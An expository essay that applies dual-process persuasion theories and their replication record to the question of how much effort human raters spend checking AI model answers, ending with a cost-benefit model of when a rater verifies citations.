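# Cognitive miser and dual-process accounts of how much effort evaluators spend

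## What a rater does and why effort matters

Developers of AI language models recruit people, usually paid, to judge the models' answers. These people are called *raters*. They mostly either score a single answer on a scale or pick the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use the judgements to evaluate a model, for instance to check whether a new version improves on the last. They also use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from many human judgements to predict how a rater would judge a new answer. Its predictions then guide the language model's training.

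Both uses depend on the ratings tracking how good the answers are. Some qualities are easy to judge, such as whether a limerick rhymes. But a wrong answer about medicine or tax law can look just like a right one, and the rater then has to decide how much effort to put into telling them apart. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision for decades, though mostly in people reading persuasive messages. Two of their theories, the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) and the heuristic-systematic model (HSM), took shape around 1980, as did a simpler view of people as *cognitive misers*, who tend to save mental effort by taking shortcuts.

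### Reading, thinking and checking

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a language model which common medicines interact with it, and the model gives a 500-word answer that cites six sources. A rater needs about 2 minutes to read the answer. Checking it against the sources takes another 20, because for each citation the rater has to find the paper, locate the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. With these numbers, which are invented for illustration, a rater could read 30 such answers in an hour but could read and fully check fewer than three.

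A rater who only reads the answer will catch some errors. The rater may notice a contradiction or, with a pharmacy background, a plainly false claim. But the rater will rarely catch a misplaced decimal point in a dose limit, or a citation to a real paper that reports something else. Accepting an answer with such a flaw as correct is a *missed error*. The score on the form does not show whether the rater spent 2 minutes or 22 minutes on the answer.

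A rater *checks* (or verifies) an answer by doing work that could show it to be wrong, such as opening a source, running code or redoing a calculation. *Scrutiny* is careful thought about the content presented, and it may or may not include a check. A rater could spend ten minutes on the warfarin answer, following the pharmacology step by step and testing the second paragraph against the fifth, without opening any of the six papers. If the answer misreports those papers, the rater has reasoned carefully from false premises. Some checks take almost no thought, such as clicking a link and finding that it leads nowhere.

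The persuasion literature does not draw this line sharply. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) call scrutiny "elaboration" and define it as the extent to which a person thinks carefully about information relevant to the issue. Their example of extreme effort is someone who hears a proposal for tax reform, goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new system. That person is checking, but when Petty and Cacioppo turn to persuasion itself, they narrow elaboration to scrutiny of the arguments in the message.

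Petty and Cacioppo also mention that experimenters can construct strong arguments for their studies even if this means fabricating information. This is harmless in persuasion research, but it means that a participant who thinks hard about a well-made fabrication and is convinced by it has done what the theory describes as careful processing. A rater who did the same with the warfarin answer would have missed an error. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that a person who tries to find the truth wherever it lies has no assurance of reaching it.

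### From lazy organism to cognitive miser

The idea that audiences limit how much they think entered persuasion research more or less in passing. In 1969 the psychologist William McGuire described the recipient of a persuasive message as a "lazy organism". Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, quotes his description of a person who accepts or rejects a message based on who sent it, "without really absorbing the arguments used". Chaiken later classed McGuire's remark among a few informal observations in a field that otherwise paid little attention to the idea that people may often do the minimum.

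The word "miser" came about a decade after McGuire, and accounts differ on whom to credit. Petty and Cacioppo cite Shelley Taylor's 1981 work, while Hogg and Vaughan's *Essentials of social psychology* (2010) connects the phrase with Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross in 1980. Susan Fiske and Taylor then built the idea into their 1984 textbook *Social Cognition*, which helped define the field of social cognition.

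The cognitive miser model replaced more flattering views of the human thinker, such as the rational actor who makes reasonable decisions and the "naive scientist" who weighs causes and effects. Fiske and Taylor (2020), in *Social Cognition evolves*, recall that researchers at the time deliberately set motivation aside to see how much the limits of thinking alone could explain. In this model, people take shortcuts, such as stereotypes, because their processing capacity is limited. Taylor (2008), in *From Social Psychology to Neuroscience and Back*, argues that ideal models of reasoning wrongly assume people have time to process all the information in front of them, so efficient methods are preferable even if they sometimes fail. A rater with a long queue of answers is similarly short of time.

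Fiske and Taylor now find their early picture of people as cognitive misers "a bit bloodless" because it lacked motivation and context. Later research led them to replace it with the "motivated tactician", who thinks sparingly or more deeply depending on the purpose.

The term has also changed meaning. Mussweiler, Michels and Weiss cite Taylor's 1981 work for the point that people have limited resources for processing information, which is a claim about capacity. *Slower is not always better*, a paper on a short reasoning test, attributes a later definition to Toplak and colleagues, who define miserliness as an unwillingness to go beyond default, heuristic processing. "Miser" therefore covers both a rater who accepts the warfarin answer because they cannot follow a pharmacology paper and one who accepts it because they would rather not open the paper. More pay might persuade the reluctant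 rater to read it but would not directly help the one who cannot follow it. Nobody could predict from the metaphor alone which answers a rater will examine.

### What "dual-process" means

*Dual-process* theories hold that people have two ways of thinking. One is quick, nearly effortless, and based on association and experience. The other is slow, takes effort, and can follow abstract rules. *Dual Process Theory of Thought and Default Mode Network* lists several names for the two, including System 1 and System 2, intuition and deliberation, and fast and slow thinking. The ELM and the HSM were early dual-process theories in social psychology. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* describes how similar theories then spread through research on stereotyping, impressions of other people, and decision making.

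The contrast between fast and slow thinking fits persuasion only loosely, which matters for rating because a person can think deliberately without considering the substance of what they are judging. Petty and Cacioppo describe an unprepared student taking a multiple-choice exam, who reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer and that he has already marked "c" twice, so he tries "b". A rater can likewise work out that an answer with six citations and a cautious tone probably came from the stronger of two language models, and score it accordingly. The citations and tone serve as *cues*, easily noticed features that let a person judge an answer without examining its content. Effort by itself is therefore a poor sign that a rater scrutinized the answer, and an even poorer sign that they checked it.

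### Two theories of when people look closely

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but vary in how much effort they are willing or able to put into forming them. In the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), this effort falls on a continuum from no thought about the content to a full examination of every argument. Toward the high end, people change their minds by the *central route*, through the arguments themselves. Toward the low end, they take the *peripheral route* and are persuaded by cues such as an expert source or the number of arguments.

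A person's place on the continuum depends on motivation and ability. *Motivation* is how much the person wants an accurate judgement, or has to gain from one. It is higher when the topic is personally relevant, when the person feels responsible, and in people with a strong *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *Ability* is whether the person has the knowledge, time, attention and tools to examine the content. Distraction and hard-to-understand messages lower it. The central route requires both motivation and ability, so someone who badly wants to get the matter right but cannot follow the arguments may still have to rely on cues.

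In the ELM, one feature can also affect a judgment in several ways. The six citations in the warfarin answer are evidence if the rater opens them and a cue if the rater only counts them. They could also change how closely the rater examines the rest of the answer, by making close study seem worthwhile or unnecessary.

Chaiken's theory, the HSM, makes many of the same points in different terms. In *systematic processing*, people try to understand the available information through attention and careful reasoning. *Heuristic processing* applies simple rules learned from experience and needs little time or knowledge. Chaiken and Ledgerwood give as examples "experts know best", "consensus implies correctness" and "argument length equals argument strength". The last rule is a concern for anyone who collects ratings of long answers, because raters may treat length as a sign of quality. Systematic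 processing needs motivation and ability, as the central route does, and people turn to it when simple rules leave them less confident than they want to be.

In her first statement of the theory, Chaiken described the choice as a trade-off between economy and reliability. Simple rules save effort, but people who rely on them too heavily will accept some conclusions they would have rejected after examining the arguments. She expected people to process systematically when they care more about reliability than economy. A rater who uses simple rules to judge the warfarin answer saves 20 minutes.

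The ELM and HSM disagree about what happens to cues once careful thinking begins. In the ELM, cues count for less as people scrutinize the arguments more. In the HSM, people can analyze the arguments and use cues at the same time. Careful analysis may override a cue that contradicts it, while a cue that agrees with it can have its own additional effect on the verdict. When the content is ambiguous, a cue can also bias the analysis, because a reader who expects good arguments from a credible source will tend to find them.

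Chaiken and Ledgerwood state the contrast more strongly, saying that the ELM treats its two routes as mutually exclusive. That seems too strong a reading of Petty and Cacioppo, who wrote only that cues become "relatively less important", and whose continuum leaves a middle range where arguments and cues could both have some effect. The two models' categories also don't match exactly. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, observe that systematic processing closely resembles the central route, but that Chaiken had denied that heuristic processing is the same as the peripheral route. The peripheral route is certainly broader. Petty and Cacioppo include simple emotional association in it, as when pleasant music in a commercial makes a listener warm to a candidate, and this involves no rule about who tends to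 be right.

The ELM and HSM disagree about whether more effort reliably reduces the influence of cues such as tone on a rating. Suppose a rater reads the warfarin answer closely and comes to a vague passage about antibiotics. If the ELM's trade-off holds, the answer's polished tone should matter less as the rater thinks harder. If the HSM is right, the tone may still raise the score directly, and may also lead the rater to read the vague passage more generously than it deserves. In that case, cues would still affect even diligent raters' scores.

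### A prediction about raters

The two theories agree on the conditions for careful work, and together they suggest a prediction that raters will carry out laborious checks only when motivation and ability are both high. A rater who has every reason to get the warfarin answer right but no access to the journals should end up relying on cues. So should a trained pharmacist who has full access but earns the same fee whatever the verdict and expects nobody to review it. If raters regularly opened all six sources with nothing at stake, that would count against the prediction. If raters with ample motivation and ability often skipped the sources, the prediction would be much less useful but not contradicted, because the two conditions can be necessary without being sufficient.

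Theories of persuasion were not developed to explain rating, but there is some justification for extending them to it. Petty and Cacioppo expected their principles to apply to attitude change outside persuasive messages. Chaiken and Ledgerwood go further, treating persuasion as one case of people making judgements based on information, and cite applications of the heuristic-systematic model (HSM) to negotiation, jury decisions and voting.

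Rating differs from persuasion in ways that could matter. Petty and Cacioppo hold that no attitude is absolutely correct, but the warfarin answer either describes the interactions accurately or does not. Raters are also explicitly told to evaluate, unlike the audience for a commercial, and it is hard to predict whether this raises their motivation or makes judging routine. The largest step in extending the two theories to raters is from scrutinizing an answer to checking it. Both theories were built to explain how closely people think about a message already in front of them, which takes a few minutes for the warfarin answer. Checking it means leaving the page and takes ten times as long as reading it. A willing and able rater might think hard about the answer, feel sure of it, and never check it.

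## The experiments behind the two models and how well they have held up

Most of the evidence for the two theories comes from students who read or heard a message about university policy and then said how much they agreed with it. Two early experiments, one for each theory, show how researchers used those answers to support claims about scrutiny and cues.

### Six arguments or two

Chaiken recruited 207 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts and analysed the answers of 183, excluding those who grew suspicious or missed a follow-up telephone call. The students believed they were attending the first of two sessions on opinions and group discussion, and that at the second they would give an interview on an assigned topic, either sleep habits or a switch to a three-term academic year. Each student read a sample interview transcript in which a university administrator defended an unpopular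 position, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should adopt the three-term year.

The administrator either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature, and he gave either six arguments or two. Each student expected to discuss one of two topics later, and the administrator spoke about either that topic or the other. Students who expected to discuss his topic had high *involvement*, persuasion researchers' term for how much a judgement matters to the person making it. Researchers often raise involvement to increase motivation in the laboratory.

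On a 15-point scale, highly involved students moved about 3.0 points toward the administrator's position after six arguments and about 1.3 points after two. His likability made no significant difference to them. Students with low involvement moved 2.6 points when he was likable and 1.2 points when he was unlikable, and the number of arguments made no significant difference.

Chaiken also had independent signs that involved students made more effort. The experimenter secretly timed the reading, and involved students took longer (p < .005, though she gives no times in seconds). They recalled an average of 2.4 arguments, compared with 2.0 for uninvolved students. The more favourable thoughts they listed about the arguments, the more their opinions changed, with a correlation of .41 compared with only .20 among uninvolved students.

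The statistical weakness is that finding an effect in one group and no significant effect in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. The direct test is for an *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In Chaiken's data, involvement did not interact significantly with number of arguments (p = .24) or likability (p = .25). If involvement didn't change the effect of either factor, gaps this large would still turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

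The number of arguments affected involved students mainly when the administrator was unlikable, which the averages don't show. With an unlikable administrator, these students moved 3.3 points after six arguments and only 0.5 after two. With a likable one, they moved 2.8 points after six and 2.2 after two.

In Chaiken's second experiment, 80 students at the University of Toronto each read either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one argument from a likable speaker, for a change that would come in 1981 or in 1985. This time the interaction was significant (F(1, 76) = 4.30, p < .05). Students facing the distant change moved 4.7 points for the likable speaker with one argument and 2.2 for the unlikable speaker with five. Students facing the near change moved slightly more for the unlikable speaker, but the difference was not significant. Those who faced the near change and read the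 likable speaker's single argument also reported the heaviest use of the rule that they agree with people they like. Chaiken's tentative explanation was that even motivated readers rely on their impression of the speaker when the message gives them too little information. The same may be true of a careful rater judging a two-line answer.

### Eight arguments for everyone

Six arguments contain more substance than two, but they also make a visibly longer list. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out that a student who gave the content no thought would still notice the list's length. If so, Chaiken's involved students may have just used a different cue from the uninvolved ones. Her reading times and thought listings count against this somewhat, since nobody needs extra time to see that a list is long, but they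 don't rule it out. Her later theory includes the rule that longer arguments are stronger, which makes the objection harder to dismiss.

Petty and colleagues fixed the number of arguments at eight and varied how good they were. Their 145 participants, undergraduates at the University of Missouri, sat in separate cubicles and listened over headphones to a taped proposal that seniors should pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. The students thought they were rating the tape's broadcast quality. The design was 2 × 2 × 2, meaning three factors with two levels each:

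- **Involvement.** The change would come the following year, when it would affect the listener, or in ten years, when it would not.
- **Source.** The proposal came from a local high school class, or from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education under a Princeton professor.
- **Argument quality.** The strong version used statistics and other data, such as a claim that the exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

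The table shows average attitudes toward the exam as standardized scores, where higher means more favourable. A separate group that heard no message scored −0.18.

| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, high school source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, high school source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

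Averaged across sources, strong arguments produced more agreement than weak ones, by about 1.1 points when the exam was a year away and about 0.3 when it was ten years away. Averaged across arguments, the expert source, the Carnegie Commission, produced more agreement than the high school class, by about 0.1 points for the near exam and 0.7 for the distant one. Students who would never sit the exam because it was ten years away agreed slightly more with weak arguments from the Commission than with strong arguments from the class, but this difference was not significant.

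This time involvement interacted significantly with both argument quality, F(1, 137) = 6.05, p < .02, and source expertise, F(1, 137) = 3.92, p < .05. Neither interaction was large. Their *partial eta squared* values, the share of variation each explains once the other effects in the analysis are set aside, were about .04 and .03. The source interaction was barely significant, since the usual 5% threshold is an F of about 3.91.

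As a routine check on the setup, Petty and colleagues asked listeners to rate how qualified the author was on an 11-point scale. The ratings rose from 5.7 to 6.8 when the author had better credentials, and from 4.9 to 7.6 when the arguments were strong rather than weak. Listeners inferred expertise more from the content than from the credentials. A rater could plausibly do the same with a well-argued answer and come to trust the parts they haven't examined.

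### What the postulates say about these results

Petty and Cacioppo later set out the ELM as seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. Postulates 2, 3 and 6 contribute most to explaining the Missouri results.

Postulate 2 is that effort varies with the person and the situation. The Missouri experiment used the same tapes whatever the date of the change, and moving that date alone more than tripled the effect of argument quality. This is evidence about motivation, since ability hardly varied: both groups knew equally little about the proposal beforehand. Petty and colleagues allow, though, that a personally relevant topic may also be easier to think about. The evidence on ability comes from other studies, such as those that distract people while they listen.

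Under postulate 3, one feature can play several roles, as the six citations in the warfarin answer can. Chaiken's result was ambiguous because the number of arguments in her transcripts could have mattered as substance or as a cue. Other features change how much people think. Petty and colleagues cite an experiment in which rhetorical questions made uninvolved listeners think more about a message but distracted involved listeners, who were already paying attention. If that carries over to rating, an answer that repeats the question "but is this safe?" could make a bored rater think more but distract a careful one.

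Postulate 6 is the trade-off between scrutiny and cues. In the Missouri data, the source's influence shrank from 0.7 points to 0.1, as the postulate predicts. The results for Chaiken's involved students fit it less neatly, since a likable speaker seems to have made up for missing arguments.

Critics object that postulate 3 makes the model hard to refute. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a page on a teaching website, explains that a researcher can look at almost any result and then pick the role that fits. It adds that researchers rarely measure elaboration directly and often infer it from the effect of argument quality, which elaboration is supposed to explain. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature. It applies less to the Missouri experiment, where the researchers set involvement themselves and predicted both interactions, and less to Chaiken's, which timed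 participants with a stopwatch. Studies of raters can avoid the circularity because software can log whether somebody opened a source.

### The replication record

Motivation also varies between people, and the ELM predicts that argument quality should matter more to those with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested this in 1983. They invited students who scored in the top or bottom third on a need for cognition scale and gave them strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam. Argument quality affected the high scorers much more, with a partial eta squared of .17 for the interaction (95% confidence interval .06 to .29).

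That finding was one of ten that *Many Labs 3* (2016) tried to reproduce across 20 university participant pools and an online sample, mainly to test whether effects change over the academic semester. Among the 2,365 students tested in person for this effect, the interaction was essentially zero (partial eta squared of about .00005, with a confidence interval reaching only to .002). No site found a significant interaction. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed", presumably because students still found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones overall.

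Even that overall difference was much smaller than in 1983 (partial eta squared was .033, compared with .59). This could explain the failure, because if readers hardly notice that one set of arguments is better, enjoying thinking can do little to increase the difference in how they respond. But the replicators found that sites with a bigger overall difference did not have bigger interactions; if anything, theirs were smaller. They had also cut the need for cognition scale to six items, which made it less reliable (.67, compared with .87 for the full scale), but they doubted that this alone could erase the effect in so large a sample.

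Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 with a list of possible limitations, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them. They found the interaction with their revised procedure but not with the *Many Labs 3* procedure. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) then repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. Ebersole, who had also led *Many Labs 3*, was therefore testing a procedure designed by critics of that study.

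The results partly supported each side. The interaction appeared with the revised procedure (p < .001), but it was small, with an f² of .025 (95% confidence interval .006 to .056), or a partial eta squared of about .024. The claim that the revised procedure works better than the *Many Labs 3* one did not replicate (p = .135). Both effect sizes that Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated fell outside the new confidence intervals. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised procedure for future work, with large samples.

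| Study | People | What should strengthen the effect of argument quality | Partial eta squared of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues | 145 | Involvement | .04 |
| Cacioppo, Petty and Morris | about 114 | Need for cognition | .17 |
| *Many Labs 3* | 2,365 | Need for cognition | below .001 |
| Ebersole and colleagues | 1,219 | Need for cognition | .02 |

The values for Petty and colleagues and for Ebersole and colleagues are converted from their published statistics. Part of the drop from .17 may come from study design, because comparing only the top and bottom thirds of a scale makes an effect look larger than it is across everyone. Most of the drop is probably because striking results from small samples usually shrink when the study is repeated.

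A study needs more than 300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of .02. With 145, the chance is about even. The classic experiments were therefore too small to detect such an effect reliably, and their marginal F values are what one would expect if the effect is real but modest and detecting it took some luck.

These replications concern a personality trait, and none of them varied involvement. A lab manager who wants better ratings can usually change the situation more easily than a rater's personality. The broadest evidence on involvement is Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, which pooled 134 effects and, according to Simply Psychology, "broadly confirmed" the model's central prediction. That summary supports the direction of the effect but doesn't give its size, and a pooled result can be biased if small studies that found no effect were never published.

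Motivated people seem to respond more to the quality of what they read, but the difference is unlikely to be large. On this evidence, a company that recruited raters by their need for cognition would probably gain very little.

### One process or two

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, accept most of the experimental results but deny that the results show two kinds of processing. In their *unimodel*, all persuasion is one process, in which people reason from evidence to a conclusion using if-then rules they already believe.

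Suppose an environmental specialist, Dr. Smith, says that governments should ban freon, a refrigerant, because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be illegal, learns that freon does so, and concludes that it should be banned. Another believes that experts are right, learns that Dr. Smith is an expert, and reaches the same conclusion. The ELM places these listeners on different routes. Kruglanski and Thompson think both listeners make the same kind of inference with different content, and they liken the difference to that between caplets and tablets of the same painkiller.

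Kruglanski and Thompson argue that pieces of evidence differ in how hard they are to process and how relevant they seem to the person. Motivation and ability matter, in their view, because hard evidence takes effort. They argue that in many experiments the cue happened to be short and easy while the arguments were long and hard. In the Missouri study, for example, students learned the source's credentials from a brief introduction but had to follow eight developed arguments to judge their quality. An uninvolved student might have relied on the credentials because they were easy to process, not because they were a cue. Simply Psychology gives the test case of an expert's résumé that runs to several pages. According to Kruglanski and Thompson, a cue that takes this much work to process sways only people who are thinking hard, as an argument would.

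The unimodel also has to explain why credentials lose their influence on motivated people, who could take in both kinds of evidence. The proposed explanation is that these people have worked through the arguments and so have more relevant evidence to use. Kruglanski and Thompson review several other explanations that Petty offered in 1994. The arguments may keep the source from coming to mind when the person answers, undermine the source, or make the person's opinion of it less extreme. Petty's last possible explanation, that the person remembers the source but sets it aside as irrelevant, is very close to the unimodel's.

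Defenders of the ELM reply that people can use the same information in different ways. A tired patient may agree with a doctor because of the doctor's title alone, while the same patient before major surgery may investigate what the title is worth. They can also point out that Petty and Cacioppo never required cues to be simple. Their peripheral route includes fairly complicated reasoning, such as working out that a speaker is arguing against their own interests, as long as the reasoning isn't about the merits of the case. For the HSM, Chaiken and her co-authors had already written in 1989 that motivation can increase the use of simple rules as well as careful analysis. Kruglanski and Thompson cite this as support for their own view, since it suggests that motivation acts on both kinds of evidence alike.

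Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Kruglanski and Thompson define a cue as information from outside the message. Under the ELM, an argument is whatever in the message a person finds relevant to the merits, and a cue is whatever persuades without thought about the merits. A long résumé is a cue under the unimodel's definition and could be either under the ELM's. The claim about difficulty is still a good one despite this confusion. Researchers who want to show that people treat cues differently from arguments need to make the two equally hard to process.

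The dispute doesn't change the central prediction about raters. All three models imply that a rater who lacks motivation or ability will skip a 20-minute check of six papers. The models differ on laborious cues and easy checks. For example, a rater might be able to look up the retraction history of every journal that an answer cites. This is information about sources, but it takes work, so the unimodel predicts that an indifferent rater will ignore it. If a coding answer comes with a test the rater can run in one click, the unimodel predicts that even an indifferent rater will use the result. The ELM can accommodate both outcomes, but the unimodel predicts them more directly because it puts the work a piece of evidence takes ahead of whether that evidence is a cue or an argument.

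### Persuasive arguments and true ones

All of these experiments measure scrutiny by whether people respond to argument quality. Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments from a pool that had drawn mostly favourable thoughts from students in a pretest, and their weak ones from a pool that had drawn mostly counterarguments. Quality here therefore means how favourably students respond to an argument when they think about it, and the selection took no account of whether the argument was true or even valid.

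Persuasion researchers have their own complaints about this. *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* describes argument quality in ELM research as a convenient tool that has mostly lacked a theory of why some arguments persuade. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the usual materials confound argument strength (roughly, how well an argument supports its claim) with argument valence (how welcome the claim is). In the Missouri tapes, for example, rising test scores across several universities are both better evidence than one friend's career and better news for a student, so it's unclear which the involved students responded to. A rater who prefers the answer with more welcome content would look just as sensitive to "quality" as one who prefers the better-supported answer.

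The ELM's definition also depends on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo describe research by Snyder and DeBono on advertisements for a mint-flavoured coffee, some of which sold a cozy evening by candlelight and others the flavour. People who care a lot about the image they project offered to pay more for the coffee after the image version, and people who care less offered more after the flavour version. Petty and Cacioppo agree with Snyder and DeBono that both groups took the central route, because each was examining what it considered central to the product. By the same logic, a rater who sincerely believes that a good medical answer is above all reassuring, and who studies the warfarin answer closely for reassurance, is scrutinizing it, even though the company that collects the rating would want something else.

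Argument quality can be defined independently of the audience. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) draws on a scheme by Schellens and Verhoeven that sorts arguments into types and attaches critical questions to each. For an argument that infers a cause from an effect, one question is whether there is reason to doubt that the effect occurred. This scheme is closer to what a rater needs, but a person can still answer the question just by thinking about it, while finding out whether the effect really occurred may require a check.

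None of the students in these experiments could check the claims they were given. Those in Missouri heard a tape in a cubicle and had no way to look up whether exams had raised test scores anywhere. The researchers recorded agreement, and no answer counted as a mistake. The experiments therefore show that motivated people are more sensitive to persuasive content. They did not test whether motivated people detect more errors, so it is an inference that motivated raters would.

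In one respect, the inference may be backwards. In the Missouri data, involvement lowered agreement with weak arguments, from an average of about −0.2 to −0.5, but raised agreement with strong ones, from about 0.1 to 0.6. The individual comparisons between the strong-argument groups were not significant, but Chaiken cites an earlier experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. If the statistic about test scores was false, the students who thought hardest about it would have been the most likely to believe it.

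For the warfarin answer, this suggests that extra motivation helps raters catch only the flaws visible on the page. If the answer is clear and well organized but misreports one of its six papers, a motivated rater who only reads the answer may score it higher than a bored one would. Motivation would help catch that kind of error only if it led the rater to open the paper, and no experiment in this line of research gave participants source papers to check.

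## When a rater stops checking

Even a careful rater has to stop somewhere, because there is nearly always another source to open or figure to recalculate. The HSM explains where people stop with two principles. Under the *least-effort principle*, people prefer the easier way to reach a judgement when other things are equal. Under the *sufficiency principle*, they work harder if the easier way doesn't leave them confident enough.

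The *sufficiency threshold* is how confident a person wants to be before settling on a judgement. The *confidence gap* is the difference between that level and the person's current confidence, and the HSM predicts more effort when the gap is wider.

### Closing the confidence gap

A rater opens the warfarin answer and forms an impression from its cues. If that impression leaves them less confident than they want to be, they turn to systematic processing and continue until they are confident enough or reach the limit of their time or ability.

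Suppose the six citations and the steady tone leave a rater 70% confident that the answer is right. A rater who wants to be at least 65% confident scores it immediately. One who wants to be 85% confident works through the pharmacology, finds it internally consistent, reaches 85% and stops there, also without opening any of the cited papers.

The gap widens if a rater wants more confidence or has less of it. A company could therefore get raters to put in more effort by convincing them that the ratings matter, which raises the confidence they want, or by warning them that one answer in five contains an error, which lowers the confidence they have.

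The threshold concerns how confident raters feel, which may have little to do with whether they are right. Anything that makes them more confident will narrow the gap, including a second reading or a more impressive cue. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues in which students learned that 80% of their peers supported or opposed a comprehensive exam, according to a poll of either 10 or 1,000 people. Students who would have to sit the exam gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others weighted both about equally. The students had no arguments to read, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have chosen a good cue over the substance. It suggests that people who want more confidence may still rely on cues but become choosier about them.

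A rater may also want to be confident about something other than accuracy. In another experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, people read a balanced essay before discussing the issue with a partner whose opinion they knew. Some had first read stories that encouraged them to get along with others, while the rest had read stories that encouraged accuracy. Both groups listed about the same number of thoughts on the issue, but the first group's opinions ended up much closer to the partner's. A rater whose main worry is disagreeing with the other raters could think hard about what score the others will give, become confident of it, and stop.

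### When something doesn't fit

Maheswaran and Chaiken tested the sufficiency principle in two experiments published in 1991. Participants read a persuasive message and learned what other people thought. This consensus information either matched the message, for instance when both were favourable, or clashed with it. The first experiment varied whether participants believed their task was important. In the second, all participants believed it was unimportant.

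Participants with an important task processed the message systematically whether or not it matched the consensus. Those with an unimportant task did so only when the message contradicted the consensus, and otherwise relied mostly on heuristics. The HSM explains this by the size of the gap between how confident people are and how confident they want to be. An important task makes people want more confidence than the consensus cue can give them. When the task is unimportant, the cue gives them enough, unless the message contradicts it and pushes their confidence below even a low threshold.

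People with little motivation will sometimes read closely if something on the page doesn't fit. This weakens the prediction that careful work needs high motivation, at least for close reading. The same may not be true of checks, because finding six papers takes far more effort than rereading a short message.

Surprise doesn't always increase effort, however. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) cite Maheswaran and Chaiken's result but also review evidence that people process a message *less* when its source takes an unexpected position. Both findings could hold if surprise can either raise or lower confidence. Someone who argues against their usual side may seem unusually honest, so the listener may see less need to examine the argument. If so, raters might check an answer less when it includes a weakness in one of its own sources, because it seems candid.

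Comparing two answers can alert a rater to errors, because the answers sometimes contradict each other. If one says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and the other says it is dangerous, at least one must be wrong, and a rater who notices should feel less sure of both. But two answers from the same language model may well share an error, and their agreement will then reassure the rater.

### Putting a price on the check

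The HSM has no unit for comparing effort with confidence, so it can't predict whether a particular rater will spend 20 minutes on the warfarin answer. A simple cost-benefit rule can. The rule is an illustration, not a finding about raters. It tells the rater to check when

*q* × *d* × *B* > *c*

where:

- *q* is the rater's estimate of the probability that the answer contains an error
- *d* is the chance that the check will reveal an error if there is one
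- *B* is what the rater gains by catching it
- *c* is what the check costs the rater.

Suppose the rater thinks the warfarin answer has a 20% chance of containing an error, and the check would reveal it half the time. The company audits 5% of ratings and deducts $20 for each missed error it finds, so catching an error saves the rater $1 on average. The expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1, or $0.10. If the rater's time is worth $30 an hour, the 20-minute check costs $10, while the expected gain equals the value of 12 seconds of work.

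| Situation | *q* | *B* | Expected gain | Work it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.20 | $1 | $0.10 | 12 seconds |
| More polished answer | 0.05 | $1 | $0.025 | 3 seconds |
| Company audits every rating | 0.20 | $20 | $2 | 4 minutes |
| Break-even for the full check | 0.20 | $100 | $10 | 20 minutes |

The company would need a penalty of $2,000 to raise *B* to $100 while still auditing 5% of ratings. However suspicious the rater is, a *B* of $1 never justifies more than 2 minutes of checking, because *q* and *d* can't exceed 1.

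The first prediction is that raters will catch errors that are quick to expose and miss those that take longer. Clicking a citation takes about 5 seconds, or 4 cents of the rater's time. If the click has a one-in-four chance of exposing an error when the answer contains one, it is worth 5 cents, slightly more than the time it takes. The rater will then find some invented citations but will miss a real paper cited for something it doesn't report. A click that turns up nothing also gives the rater less reason to keep checking, because it lowers their estimate of the chance of an error from 20% to about 16%. Researchers can test this prediction by planting errors of different types and counting which ones raters find.

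The second prediction is that raters check convincing answers less. If polish lowers *q* to 0.05, the same click is worth little more than a cent and is no longer worth making. Skipping it is sensible if polished answers do contain fewer errors. But if developers make answers more polished without making them more accurate, raters will check less and miss more errors. In this example, polish affects only the very quick checks, because the rater would have skipped the 20-minute one anyway.

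The rule also gives a value for the sufficiency threshold, which depends partly on how long the check takes. A rater should stop once *q* falls to *c* / (*d* × *B*). If *B* is $100 and *d* is 0.5, a rater needs to be 90% confident to skip a 10-minute check, but only 80% confident to skip a 20-minute one.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper about reading AI-written science, derives a similar limit. Its readers can trust a paper, verify it or ignore it. A reader's level of trust is the probability they give to the paper being right. Verifying beats trusting only if this probability is at most 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of verifying and L is the loss from relying on a wrong paper. There is also a lower limit, since verifying beats ignoring only if the probability is at least c/V, where V is the value of a correct paper.

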